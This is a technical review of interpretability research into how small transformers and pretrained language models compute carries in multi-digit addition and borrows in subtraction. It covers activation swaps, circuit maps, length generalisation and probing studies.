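A backup component may also become active only when the main one is missing. Swapping is less likely than ablation to trigger it, because the main component still supplies a normal value. To keep later components from compensating, the researcher can hold their outputs at their base-run values, except in components that should respond to the carry.

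### Mappings that do the sum themselves

If a linear search finds no carry, a match found by a more flexible search may not show that the network carries. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the rotation in distributed alignment search can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that the internal vectors in each layer still identify the input, and that every possible answer can result from some setting of those vectors.

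A flexible enough mapping can compute the carry itself, so the swap can score perfectly even if the network never computes a carry. If the vectors for 243 + 516 identify the addition problem, the mapping can recover the digits, calculate the carry and put it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, it can convert the result into whatever vectors make the network answer 769.

This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues used flexible mappings on networks with random weights, which couldn't do the tasks at all. The accuracy exceeded 80 per cent on a small network for comparing pairs of inputs. It reached 100 per cent on untrained language models, where the task was to work out which of two people receives an object.

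The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. The equivalent test for addition is to leave some digit pairs out of the training data and test the mapping on them. This matters because the units column has only 100 possible pairs, so a flexible mapping could memorise which ones carry.

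Muratore and Mathis used only linear mappings for this reason. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, since Sutter and colleagues found that even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Researchers who use only linear mappings could also miss a carry that the network stores non-linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained language model both stores non-linearly and uses. Anyone who proposes that the carry is the first such variable should show that the mapping works on new digit pairs and fails on an untrained network.

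### Checklist for a carry swap

1. Write down the complete answer that each candidate variable predicts, and use pairs for which the predictions differ.
2. Include sources with the same carry as the base but different digits, and score them separately from those that flip the carry.
3. Above the tens, include sources with a cascade and bases both with and without a carry from below.
4. Swap from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, and report both scores.
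5. Count a swap as a success only if every digit of the answer is as predicted.
6. Run the same pairs with no swap, with the whole vector and with a random subspace of the same size.
7. Fit the subspace on some digit pairs and test it on others. Repeat the search on an untrained network.
8. Swap components that might hold copies of the carry one at a time, then together.

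## Deeper models that resolve long carries from left to right

In plain format, a two-layer network has to resolve an entire chain of carries before it writes the first digit. In the 2026 version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke and colleagues propose an algorithm for this and test it on 46 networks. An earlier version relied mostly on ablations and plots of internal vectors from a few networks, and described one five-digit adder as "known-good". In the 2026 version, they add activation swaps and treat the algorithm as "a hypothesis to be attacked, not defended". The swaps give good evidence that the networks resolve long carries, but also suggest that they do this later and less gradually than the algorithm describes.

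### The 46 networks

The networks handle numbers of 5 to 15 digits and write the highest digit first. Most have two or three layers and three or four heads per layer. Quirke and colleagues settled on two layers for networks that perform a single operation and usually three for those that both add and subtract. They tested every network on a million questions, and 29 of the 46 made fewer than ten errors.

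| Trained to do | Networks | Fewer than ten errors per million |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction | 7 | 2 |
| Both, from random weights | 9 | 4 |
| Both, starting from a trained addition network | 14 | 10 |

For networks that do both operations, the limit in the last column applies to each operation separately. Two of these networks pass despite making more than ten errors across the two operations.

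The three addition networks that missed the limit were the one-layer network and the two with the longest numbers. The 15-digit network narrowly missed it with ten errors, and the 13-digit network made only one error.

### Following one sum through the map

Quirke and colleagues published a map of one five-digit addition network with two layers and three heads. The map gives a task to each node, meaning one attention head or one MLP at one token position. They took it from an earlier version of the paper and rewrote it in the new notation. To build it, they looked at which digits each head attends to and which answer digits go wrong without each node. They also plotted the heads' outputs to see whether sums fell into groups matching a column's three possible carry states.

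The table follows 55555 + 44448 = 100003 through the map. Every column above the units sums to 9, so the carry from the units has to pass through all of them. This network doesn't put a plus or minus sign before its answers, so it writes the leading digit immediately after the equals sign.

| Token just read | What the network computes, according to the map | Values | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
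| Hundreds digit of the second number | T_2 | U | |
| Tens digit of the second number | T_1 | U | |
| Units digit of the second number | c_2 = TriAdd(T_1, T_0) | 1 | |
| Equals sign | c_4 = TriAdd(T_3, TriAdd(T_2, c_2)), then c_5 = TriAdd(T_4, c_4) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Leading digit | Base sum of column 4, and c_4 again | 9, 1 | 0 |
| Ten-thousands digit | Base sum of column 3, and c_3 = TriAdd(T_2, c_2) | 9, 1 | 0 |
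| Thousands digit | Base sum of column 2, and c_2 again | 9, 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds digit | Base sum of column 1, and the local carry of the units | 9, 1 | 0 |
| Tens digit | Base sum of column 0 | 3 | 3 |

The network starts working out the carries before it has read all of the second number. It can classify the hundreds column as soon as it reads the second number's hundreds digit, because it has already read the first number's. But it doesn't use the top two columns until the equals sign, where it needs them for the leading digit.

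Ablation supports part of this account. Removing a first-layer head at the units digit of the second number damaged the top four answer digits but not the tens or the units. We would expect this whether the head supplies c_2, the carry into the hundreds, or only T_1, so the ablation doesn't show that the network has combined two columns by this point. The plots don't settle the question either, because Quirke and colleagues couldn't tell whether this head's output has two states or three, and they had no similar way of looking at what the MLP adds.

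They also wrote the algorithm as a program, which did a million additions without an error. This shows that the algorithm is correct, but doesn't show whether the network uses it.

### Which steps are the school's

At each answer digit, the network in the map does what a person does in a column. It finds the base sum, adds the carry from the right, and keeps the last digit. The network also marks columns as undecided, which a person never has to do because they already know the carry into a column when they reach it. A person works out each carry once, whereas the network works out c_4 for the leading digit and again for the next digit, and also recomputes c_2.

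Quirke and colleagues call their algorithm left-to-right, which is certainly true of the order in which the network writes. It is less clearly true of the carries. Their formula for the carry out of the hundreds combines the higher columns first:

c_3 = TriAdd(TriAdd(T_2, T_1), T_0)

The map has the opposite order, from low columns to high ones, as a person would work. It starts with c_2, uses that to find c_4, and uses c_4 to find c_5. TriAdd gives the same result for either grouping, so correct answers don't distinguish between them.

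A second map shows a six-digit network classifying the columns in what Quirke and colleagues call a "semi-random order", which matches neither of the previous two. The network classifies the hundreds and tens when it reads the tens digit of the second number, and the thousands when it reads the units digit. It classifies the units at the equals sign, along with a second copy of the tens, and the top two columns last, at the plus sign that begins the answer.

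### A missing step

The five-digit map can't be complete. It places T_2 and c_2 in the first layer, at the last digits of the second number, and c_4, which is supposed to use both, in a first-layer head at the equals sign. But a first-layer head can't use what the first layer computes at other positions.

Removing the earlier nodes causes errors, so the head at the equals sign can't simply be recomputing everything from the digits. The earlier nodes' results must reach the answer through attention heads in the second layer, but the map doesn't list any. A map of another five-digit network, whose answers begin with a sign, does include second-layer heads at the positions where the network outputs the answer.

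This affects the algorithm as well as the diagram. The network can classify columns at several positions in the first layer, but it can't refine a carry from token to token. It has to combine the results in the second layer, at the position where it uses them.

### The same parts in 27 networks

To see whether other networks have the same parts, Quirke and colleagues wrote a program that searches each network for a node to fill every role in the algorithm. A candidate must attend to the right digits, be at a position where its result could still be useful, and produce output that forms the expected groups. It also can't come before the nodes whose results it needs. For example, a node for c_2 can't come before the nodes for T_1 and T_0. The six-digit network has more than 30 such ordering constraints. The program then ablates each candidate to check that it has the predicted effect.

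In all 27 accurate networks that add, including those that also subtract, the search found parts that fill every role. For the largest networks, the maps lack labels for some of the heads that use the carries.

The search discards any node that breaks the constraints, so the map it produces can't break them. The test is whether the search finds a node for every role, and how hard that is depends on how many nodes could fit a role by accident. Running the same search for a different algorithm, or on the 17 less accurate networks, would give a baseline. Most of the ordering constraints would also hold for other exact procedures, since any such procedure has to look at two columns before combining them.

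The 27 networks also count as fewer than 27 independent trials. Ten of them started from the weights of a trained addition network, so they could have inherited its parts. The other 17 started from random weights but used only three different seeds.

The networks differ mostly in which head does a task and how many heads share it. Some use two heads for each base sum, while others use one. Some compute the local carry, which is unnecessary because they already have the three-way state. Longer training may remove some of this duplication. Two five-digit networks with the same seed both made no errors in a million sums, but the one trained for 15,000 steps used 30 attention nodes and the one trained for 40,000 used 22.

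Quirke's *QuantaMaths* publishes a six-digit network with two files. One records direct observations, such as attention patterns, and the other lists which node implements which step of the hypothesized algorithm. Because the files are separate, someone with a different algorithm in mind can start from the same observations.

### What the mapped nodes can do alone

If the map contains every node the network needs, the network should still add when only the mapped nodes work. Quirke and colleagues tested this on a five-digit network with 152 nodes (19 token positions, each with six heads and two MLPs). They kept the 48 mapped nodes and replaced the outputs of the other 104 with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 nodes chosen at random.

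The random sets are an easy comparison to beat. Suppose the network needs one particular node for each of the six answer digits. A random set of 48 nodes would include all six less than once in a thousand tries, so we would expect it to fail whatever algorithm the network used. A harder and more informative comparison would exchange a few of the mapped nodes for unmapped ones at the same positions.

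A score of 0.94 is also weak evidence about long carries unless the test included many of them. If the test used random sums, the 48 nodes could have failed on every cascade of two or more columns, which make up 1.35 per cent of the total, and still reached 0.94. Barez and colleagues warn that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases, which in addition problems are the long cascades. Scores for each cascade length would show whether the 48 nodes fail on the long ones.

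The retained accuracy fell to 0.62 with a harsher replacement, in which the unmapped nodes received their outputs from other sums instead of averages. An average doesn't favor any particular digits, but an output from another sum can push the network towards a wrong answer. So the unmapped nodes have some influence on the network's answers, even if it can mostly add correctly without their information.

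### Swapping the carry

The most direct evidence comes from interventions on four networks. Two only add, and the other two add and subtract. Each pair covers six and eight digits.

Quirke and colleagues first swapped activations between sums that differed in the deciding carry, such as the carry out of the units in 55555 + 44448. When a swap changed only the deciding carry, the affected answer digit changed and the others stayed the same. Swaps between sums with the same carry didn't have this effect, so disturbing the network wasn't enough to cause the change.

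Quirke and colleagues then used path patching to find out where the carry comes from. Unlike an ordinary swap, which affects everything that depends on a node, path patching changes only what one chosen node receives from another. The heads that deliver the carry to the answer take it from nodes near the end of the second number. The carry is also present at the equals sign, but the network doesn't rely on that copy.

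The model delivers the carry through redundant nodes, and the carry failed only when a whole class of them was removed together. This explains why earlier work, which mostly removed one node at a time, had trouble confirming the resolved carry.

In a third test, they gradually changed the input to the part that adds the carry, from its value without a carry to its value with one. The response changed in a step, as expected if a carry is either present or absent. A step in the chosen digit alone would be weak evidence, because the network always picks the digit with the highest score, so its choice would switch abruptly even if the scores changed gradually. A step in the scores would be more convincing. The same pattern appeared in networks that add numbers of five different lengths, from 5 to 13 digits, and in both networks that also subtract.

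These tests support a stronger claim than the node search does. They show that information about the carry reaches the answer along particular paths and changes the digit as column addition predicts. But they cover far fewer networks, and it is easier to confirm that a resolved carry reaches the answer than to show how the network resolved it.

### When does the network resolve the carry?

In describing the algorithm, Quirke and colleagues write that the resolved carries are "complete by the '=' token". On this account, the network resolves more of the undecided columns with each token it reads and has every carry ready by the end of the question.

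Causal tests by Quirke and colleagues, however, show that each column has only a local carry early on, which is 0 or 1. The resolved carry appears later, in the second layer, at the position where the network is about to write the digit that needs it. The delay was two tokens for five- and six-digit numbers and three tokens for eight-digit numbers. Quirke and colleagues call the resolution lazy.

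The five-digit network writes its leading digit at the equals sign, so the carry out of the top column must be ready there under any algorithm. The map shows that it is, which seems to agree with the first account but doesn't favor it over others. The six-digit network is a better test because it writes a plus sign before the leading digit, which gives it one more token to work with. It first classifies the top two columns at that plus sign, so if the map is right, it can't yet have resolved the carry out of them at the equals sign. The network seems to finish a carry only when it needs it.

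Taken together with the limit on what a two-layer network can pass along, the evidence favors this version of the algorithm:

1. The first layer classifies columns, mostly while the network reads the last digits of the question.
2. When the network is about to write a digit, the second layer collects what it needs from those positions and resolves the carry into that column.
3. The final MLP adds this carry to the base sum.
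4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next digit.

This is closer to carry-lookahead than to a running value that the network refines from left to right. The network computes a separate carry for each digit, and it doesn't need any other finished carry to compute the top one.

Quirke and colleagues first hypothesized that the two-layer network used the full lookahead formula, with a separate term for every column in which the carry might have started. They dropped this hypothesis because their "intuition" was that the network didn't have enough useful nodes before the leading digit to compute all the terms. (A second hypothesis, in which the network stores each column's total as a number from 0 to 18, left some of the necessary nodes without a purpose.) But the number of nodes isn't a strong reason to reject lookahead, because the network wouldn't need a node for each term if a head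 could attend to the nearest lower column that doesn't sum to 9.

It is still unclear how the network represents which columns sum to 9. Local carries alone can't resolve a cascade, because they don't distinguish a sum of 9 from a sum of 8. Plots of the heads' outputs show three separate groups, so the outputs contain this information in some form. The network may keep two signals for each column, one for "carries" and one for "sums to 9", like the generate and propagate signals in an adder circuit. Or it may keep a single three-way state. A test that only compares carries with non-carries would make that state look two-way.

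Swapping between digit sums of 8 and 9 would help to decide this. The base could be 345 + 258 = 603 and the source 335 + 258 = 593, both padded with zeros to the length the network expects. The tens sum to 9 in the base and 8 in the source, and the units carry in both. If the node copied from the source holds only a local carry, the answer should stay at 603. If it holds the three-way state, the tens will no longer pass the carry on, and the network should write 503.

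### Subtraction and the gap in the map

Subtraction can use the same algorithm with borrows in place of carries. A column borrows if its top digit is smaller than its bottom digit, and doesn't if the top digit is larger. If the two are equal, it borrows only if the column to its right does, so its state is U. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 borrow, 45 don't, and 10 are undecided. The proportions are the same in addition, so long cascades of borrows are as rare as long cascades of carries.

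Subtraction is harder mainly because of the sign. For example, 325 - 129 = +196 but 325 - 329 = -004. The network writes the sign first, and the answer is negative exactly when the top column has to borrow, so it has to resolve the entire cascade of borrows before it writes anything. If the answer is negative, it then has to subtract the first number from the second. It can't reuse the borrows from the original subtraction, which can be different. For example, the units column borrows in 325 - 329 but not in 329 - 325.

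Most of the networks trained only to subtract made hundreds or thousands of errors per million. The starting weights seem to matter a lot. Two six-digit networks of the same size, trained for the same number of steps but with different seeds, made 2 and 3,889 errors. For this reason, Quirke and colleagues mostly study subtraction in the networks that also add.

Many nodes in these networks are used for both addition and subtraction. An earlier version of the study describes a six-digit network that started with 48 nodes from a trained adder. After training on both operations, 39 of the 48 helped with at least two of three kinds of question: additions, subtractions with a positive answer, and subtractions with a negative answer. In the map of a similar network, a single head at one position supplies a column's local carry and the borrows for both kinds of subtraction. Other heads attend to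 the operation sign and the sign of the answer, which determine which result the network uses. In tests on a six-digit network, this choice depended on many directions in the internal vectors rather than one.

This result and that of *Modular Arithmetic* seem to conflict, but both could be true of the same network. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that pretrained language models use largely separate circuits for addition and subtraction, but it compares individual neurons. A node here is a whole head or MLP, and one MLP can serve both operations with different neurons.

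One node in the networks that both add and subtract has no counterpart in the algorithm or in any school method. It works at the first digit of the question, before the operation or the second number appears. Quirke and colleagues think it predicts the sign of the answer, since a number that starts with 8 or 9 is likely to be the larger of the two. The prediction is sometimes wrong, so other nodes must be able to override it.

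The test that kept only the mapped nodes exposed a larger problem. The table shows how much of its accuracy each network retained when the other nodes gave average outputs.

| Network | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five digits, addition only | 0.94 | | |
| Six digits, both operations | 0.89 | about 0.5 | about 0.37 |
| Eight digits, both operations | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

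Quirke and colleagues found that the maps were missing a group of last-layer heads that deliver the borrows needed for subtraction. Subtraction recovered after they restored a small number of these heads. They also examined what the heads copy and swapped the heads' activations as a group.

The search probably missed these heads because they are redundant, so removing any one of them changes little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of this problem. Two internal nodes both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with either node alone gives every answer correctly. Setting each node separately and seeing how the full network responds helps, whereas choosing the smallest circuit doesn't, because the two circuits are the same size.

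Similarly, a set of nodes that keeps a network's accuracy high may not be the set that the intact network uses. The 48 nodes of the five-digit adder are enough for most sums, but other nodes could hold the same information. This also limits the evidence from the repair, because Quirke and colleagues looked for heads that would restore subtraction in the networks where it had failed. The group swaps are better evidence of what those heads do in an intact network.

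### Testing an algorithm on the networks it came from

Quirke and colleagues studied the networks first, wrote an algorithm to explain what they saw, and then tested it on networks of the same family. As a result, the algorithm isn't just a textbook method forced onto the data. The risk is that an explanation fitted to certain observations will pass any test that repeats them.

The node search has this weakness, because it looks for the same attention patterns, groups and ablation effects that suggested the algorithm. The swaps and path tests are more independent, because they could have shown that changing the carry had no effect or changed the wrong digits. They did contradict the algorithm on when the network resolves the carry. The test of the mapped nodes also contradicted the maps for subtraction. These results make it easier to believe that the tests could have failed elsewhere.

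It also helps that the early versions worked out the algorithm on five- and six-digit addition, while the 2026 tests include eight-digit networks. But all the networks came from one group and were trained by the same method on similar data. The detailed causal work covers four of them, and the test that kept only the mapped nodes used a single seed for each kind of network.

Even if the algorithm passes these tests, others may fit too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies a small network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Four of 56 possible logical formulas for XOR were valid matches for this network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that some networks trained on modular addition run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. The spare local carries and repeated states in the adders could be copies of this kind,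 and a map that gives each node one role in one algorithm would hide them.

Other researchers' results support the general plan more strongly than the details. Kruthoff's two-layer decoders divide the work between their layers in much the same way. This fits the lazy version of the algorithm well, though their three-digit sums contain no long cascades of carries.

In multiplication, Satariyan and colleagues also found a carry just before the digit that needs it, but changing it reliably required carefully matched examples. When they changed a carry from 5 to 10 by copying vectors from matched examples, the digit changed as predicted in 85 to 95 per cent of cases. When they used an average over unmatched examples instead, the success rate fell to about 10 per cent, because the average mixed the carry with differences in the column's own total. A failed swap in an adder could have the same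 cause.

None of these studies shows how the second layer picks the right column in a long cascade, but a small change to the earlier example would test one possibility. In 55555 + 44448, only the units can start the carry that sets the leading digit. In 55655 + 44448 = 100103, the hundreds sum to 10 and start that carry, whatever the units sum to. If a second-layer head attends to the nearest column that doesn't sum to 9, its attention should move from the position that holds the units' state to the one that holds the hundreds'. Changing the units' state should then no longer affect the leading digit. If the head instead collects information from every column and the MLP selects the right one, the head's attention should stay about the same for both sums.

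## Longer numbers and pretrained language models

The school method works for numbers of any length, but researchers have traced how carrying works mostly in networks trained on numbers of one length. The parts they found could implement a general method or one that works only at that length, and testing the networks on longer numbers can help show which.

### From three digits to six

Kruthoff trained two-layer encoders on three-digit sums padded with zeros to six digits, then tested them on real six-digit sums. The encoders got only 10 to 15 per cent right.

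One of these networks got worse at six-digit sums as training went on, with accuracy falling from about 20 per cent after 500 epochs to 2 per cent after 1,000. At epoch 500, its attention formed a staircase across all six columns, and an attention head brought in information from the column to the right. Kruthoff writes that all the parts of the carrying algorithm were in place by then. The detailed results give weaker support for this, because the internal vectors separated less cleanly in the top three columns and the final MLP had no clear role in carrying. With further training, the attention patterns in those columns broke down.

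Kruthoff doesn't know why. One possible reason is that the top three columns contained only zeros during training. Keeping the parts of the network that add digits there would then not lower the loss, while weight decay would shrink any weights that don't help with three-digit sums.

Kruthoff found that adding a few long sums to the training data made a large difference. A network trained on the 150,150 three-digit sums and 100 random six-digit ones got 93 per cent of six-digit sums right. A hundred examples seem far too few to learn six-digit addition from scratch, so the network probably reused much of what it had learned from short sums. But it carried differently from the three-digit networks. A first-layer head did much of the carrying in the top three columns, and the final MLP, which adds the carried one in the three-digit networks, mainly corrected digits that needed no carry.

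Kruthoff also took the network from epoch 500 and trained it briefly on 500 six-digit sums. It then correctly answered 94 per cent of six-digit sums and 97 per cent of three-digit sums. The overall size of its weights changed by only 0.2 per cent, which Kruthoff takes as a sign that the network stayed close to the original. This is weak evidence, since individual weights can change a lot while their overall size stays the same.

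Neither result is much evidence about long cascades of carries, which are rare in random sums. The method also worked less well in decoders. Adding 500 long sums to the training data brought a decoder to only 59 per cent accuracy on six-digit sums and made it less accurate on three-digit sums.

### When the hundreds digit is only a carry

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data), Shintani (2026) examined what goes wrong when a network is given longer numbers than it was trained on. The network is a tiny decoder modelled on microGPT, a teaching program by Andrej Karpathy. It has one layer, four heads and vectors of 16 numbers, and it writes answers in plain format. Shintani trained it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written as in 49+07=056, and tested it on sums of three-digit numbers.

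The training sums cover every case of column addition, because the tens column includes all 100 digit pairs, both with and without an incoming carry. Someone who had learned these 200 cases as a rule for any column could add numbers of any length, but the network could not. Shintani fixed one problem at a time with extra training data, and each fix exposed another problem.

| Problem | Extra training data | Result |
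|---|---|---|
| The network fails when the same sums have an extra zero in front | The two-digit sums, also written with three digits | 44% of these sums right, up from 0.08% |
| The hundreds digit shows only a carry | Examples aimed at the hundreds digit | Top two digits right in 31 to 69% of three-digit sums, up from at most 4% |
| Correct upper digits come with wrong lower digits | Lower digits taught together with the correct upper digits | 54 to 70% of whole answers right, compared with 31 to 42% for a control |
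| The tens digit is wrong | Examples aimed at the errors in the tens | 82% right on sums that carry into the thousands, compared with 66% for a control |

The last row comes from a larger network with two layers and vectors of 32 numbers.

The digits in 049+007=0056 are at different positions than in 49+07=056, so a network that has learned each position separately has to learn them again. This layout problem is separate from carrying. Simplified versions of the place-value position schemes didn't solve it. The original schemes extended to longer numbers, but in networks trained on many lengths, mostly with reversed answers. Showing the network both layouts helped, but its accuracy on the original two-digit sums fell from 92 to 59 per cent, so a network this small had not learned either layout well.

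The carry flag is a more interesting failure because it is consistent with all the training data. In a two-digit sum, both numbers have 0 in the hundreds, so the correct hundreds digit is the carry from the tens. The largest total is 99 + 99 = 198, so this digit is always 0 or 1. A network that ignores the hundreds digits of the two numbers and writes the carry is therefore right on all 10,000 training sums.

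| Sum | Correct hundreds digit | Carry flag |
|---|---|---|
| 049 + 007 = 0056 | 0 | 0 |
| 055 + 048 = 0103 | 1 | 1 |
| 231 + 425 = 0656 | 6 | 0 |
| 555 + 448 = 1003 | 0 | 1 |

The thousands digit is always 0 in training, so a network can learn to always write 0 there. Combined with the carry flag, this gives a wrong answer to every sum in which either number has a nonzero hundreds digit, because the flag can then be right only if the hundreds digits sum to 10, when the thousands digit should be 1. Before the repair, Shintani's network got no three-digit sums right except for 0.7 per cent of those that carry into the thousands. Kruthoff's padded encoders had the same problem, since the top three digits of their training answers were always 0.

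At the hundreds position, the network gave the flag digit a higher score than the correct digit. Training on the targeted examples reversed this order, while training on the same amount of extra familiar data did not. After the repair, the network's attention also shifted from the lower digits to the upper ones. But the digit scores compare the flag only with the correct digit, so they don't show that the network reliably outputs 0 or 1 according to the carry. It might also be detecting whether the total is at least 100, which in two-digit sums is the same as a carry out of the tens.

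The next failure is harder to reconcile with column addition, in which the tens and units digits don't depend on the hundreds digit. After the repair to the hundreds digit, the top two digits were often right, but both lower digits were also right in only 5 to 8 per cent of those cases. In this layout, the network had seen only answers that began with 00 or 01, and it may have learned the lower digits as continuations of those beginnings. Lee and colleagues found a similar dependence in a plain-format network, which often got the units digit wrong when the digits before it were random. In Shintani's network, teaching the upper digits alone barely helped, teaching the lower digits alone helped somewhat, and teaching them together helped most.

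Shintani describes the remaining problem as an error whose direction depends on the carry. The tens digit tends to be too low when the tens column produces no carry and too high when it does. But random wrong digits would produce the same pattern. If the lower digits are random, the correct tens digit averages about 6 without a carry from the tens column and about 3 with one, so a random digit is usually too low in the first case and too high in the second. The success of the targeted repair is better evidence than the direction of the errors. Shintani didn't trace the circuit behind any of the four problems.

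### Pretrained models that look one column ahead

Language models trained on ordinary text have probably seen sums of many lengths, so they might have learned a more general way to carry. The models in the studies below came out between 2023 and 2025 and are not the newest.

Some parts of pretrained language models resemble those of the small transformers. In 2024, Kruthoff gave four-digit sums to Alpaca 7B, Llemma 7B and Zephyr 7B. Each had more than 160 attention heads with at least a partial staircase pattern. Removing two of these heads from Llemma lowered its accuracy from 87 to 30 per cent. In a later layer, Llemma's internal vectors also formed groups by whether a carry was due, as in the small encoders. Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive, since nobody changed those vectors to see whether the answer would change too.

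Pretrained models seem to have trouble with cascading carries. In 2025, *The Lookahead Limitation* proposed that models look only one column ahead for a carry, and tested this on Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which write one digit per token. On three-digit sums, these models did well when the tens alone determined the carry into the hundreds, but had trouble when the tens summed to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B write three digits per token, but they showed the same weakness between tokens. In six-digit sums, they often got the thousands digit wrong when a carry from the tens had to pass through the hundreds.

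The rule fits some of these models better than others. The paper's prediction of 97.4 per cent accuracy on the leading digit assumes that all 19 column totals are equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 is more common than 1 in 19, so a model that looks one column ahead and otherwise guesses should get about 95 per cent right. Mistral-7B got 94 per cent and Gemma-2-2B got 92 per cent, roughly as expected. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8 per cent, so it must use the units in many of the sums where they matter.

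The paper also reports that probes could barely read the units digit of the answer while Mistral and Gemma were writing the hundreds digit. This doesn't rule out a longer lookahead, because resolving a cascade of carries takes only the carry from the units, not the units digit itself.

The errors give mixed evidence about whether the model adds column by column. For 246 + 155 = 401, when the model started with 3, it tended to write 391, not 301, as we would expect if it inferred from the 3 that the tens had produced no carry. But for 256 + 142 = 398, when it started with 4, it tended to write 400, whereas inferring a carry from the 4 would give 408. The paper's explanation, that the model stays close to the true total after its first mistake, fits both cases.

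In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) read the correct hundreds digit from Gemma 2 2B's internal vectors with over 90 per cent accuracy, although the model's own digit was wrong in about half of the sums. The model might therefore resolve the cascade and then fail to use the result. But with so many errors in the dataset, if most of them occur when the tens digits add up to 9, the model will have got few of those sums right. A probe could then do well by switching to the other possible hundreds digit whenever the tens digits add up to 9, without any information about the units.

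### Digit circuits and the carry between them

In August 2025, *Modular Arithmetic* reported separate groups of MLP neurons for the hundreds, tens and units in Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B. Swapping one group between sums tended to change only the corresponding digit. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the hundreds neurons changed only the hundreds digit in 68.5 per cent of cases.

The researchers copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, and the carry mostly did not transfer. If it had, the answer should have become 582, but the probability shifted mainly to 572. Copying the tens neurons gave a similar result. However, the researchers had selected these neurons using only sums without carries, so they could have missed neurons that respond only to a carry.

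*The Lookahead Limitation* describes copying Gemma-2-9B's tens neurons from 347 + 482 = 829 into 347 + 231 = 578 while the model was choosing the hundreds digit. The probability of a 6 rose by about 49 percentage points, and the probability of the original 5 fell by about as much. Since neither answer contains a 6, the swap must have moved either a carry or the tens total from which the model works one out, rather than a finished hundreds digit. The carry came directly from the tens, so the test doesn't show whether Gemma can resolve a cascade.

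Tokenisation could explain why the swaps had different effects in Llama and Gemma. Gemma outputs one digit at a time, so when it outputs the hundreds digit, it needs the tens only for their carry. Llama outputs all three digits as one token, so its tens neurons have to supply the tens digit itself, and other neurons may handle the carry.

### Estimating the total instead of carrying

Other studies suggest that some models treat the numbers more like whole quantities. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. With three numbers, a carry can be 0, 1 or 2, and a probe could read it from the model's last layer with 96.8 per cent accuracy. But Wen and colleagues propose that the model works with a continuous quantity, the carry potential. If t_j is the total of the digits in column j, the potential for column i is

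Φ_i = t_(i-1)/10 + t_(i-2)/100 + t_(i-3)/1000 + ...

The exact carry is the potential rounded down. In 555 + 448, the potential for the carry into the thousands is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003, so the carry is 1. In 555 + 444, it is 0.999, so the carry is 0. Wen and colleagues estimate that the model's value for the potential has random errors of about 0.05. Errors of that size would make the two cases practically impossible to tell apart, so a model that estimates the potential should also fail on cascades.

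The model's errors did cluster where the potential was close to a whole number. This fits their account, but it would also fit a one-column lookahead, which leaves the carry uncertain in much the same region. A sum such as 350 + 250 could distinguish the two explanations. Looking one column ahead settles the carry because the tens sum to 10, but the potential is exactly 1, so a noisy estimate of it would fall below the threshold about half the time.

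Wen and colleagues also changed the model's preferred digit by pushing its internal vector towards a higher carry. They took the direction from the difference between sums where the model correctly writes 4 and sums where it correctly writes 5. In the last layer, such a push would probably favour a 5 whether or not it changed the carry. A correction experiment gives better evidence that the carry is the weak point. They rebuilt each digit from probe readings of the carry and the column total, and got 86.7 per cent right. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised accuracy to 96 per cent, while replacing the column total reading with the true total raised it only to 90.5 per cent.

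In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers up to 100 and found 28 neurons in one layer that represent the total on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent. The researchers call this "base-10 addition", referring to the periods rather than to adding columns and carrying. For 18 + 4 = 22, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 2, and the circles with longer periods show roughly how big the total is. Together they determine the answer without a separate carry. Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models in which the benchmark test failed to isolate a carry, possibly because it doesn't use one for short sums.

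Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a related account of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. As *Modular Arithmetic* summarises it, one pathway estimates the answer while another finds its exact last digit. For 47 + 28, the estimate is between 71 and 79 and the last digit is 5. Only 75 fits both, so neither pathway needs to output a carry. Dalton describes this work's evidence for a conventional algorithm as suggestive but not definitive.

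### Carries in the written working

In November 2026, Dalton compared versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes could read carries about equally well in the early and final versions, but the swaps described earlier rarely changed a carry in either. The model may store carries non-linearly, or may not use them in the assumed form.

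The model may rely partly on its written working to add. Dalton blocked the final version's attention to two statements, one that computed a carry and one that used it. This changed the digit that the carry affects more often than blocking a random pair of statements did. Blocking only the statement that used the carry had little more effect than blocking a random one, perhaps because the model could still recover the carry from earlier text. Blocking both statements also disrupted other digits, so the effect can't be due to the carry alone.

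### Which parts recur

| Part | Small networks trained on sums | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing together the digits of a column | Staircase attention in most of the networks studied | Staircase attention in Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr 7B |
| Separate work for each column | Base sums | Separate neurons for each digit in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 |
| A carry from the next column | Found in one-layer and two-layer networks | Supported by a swap in Gemma-2-9B |
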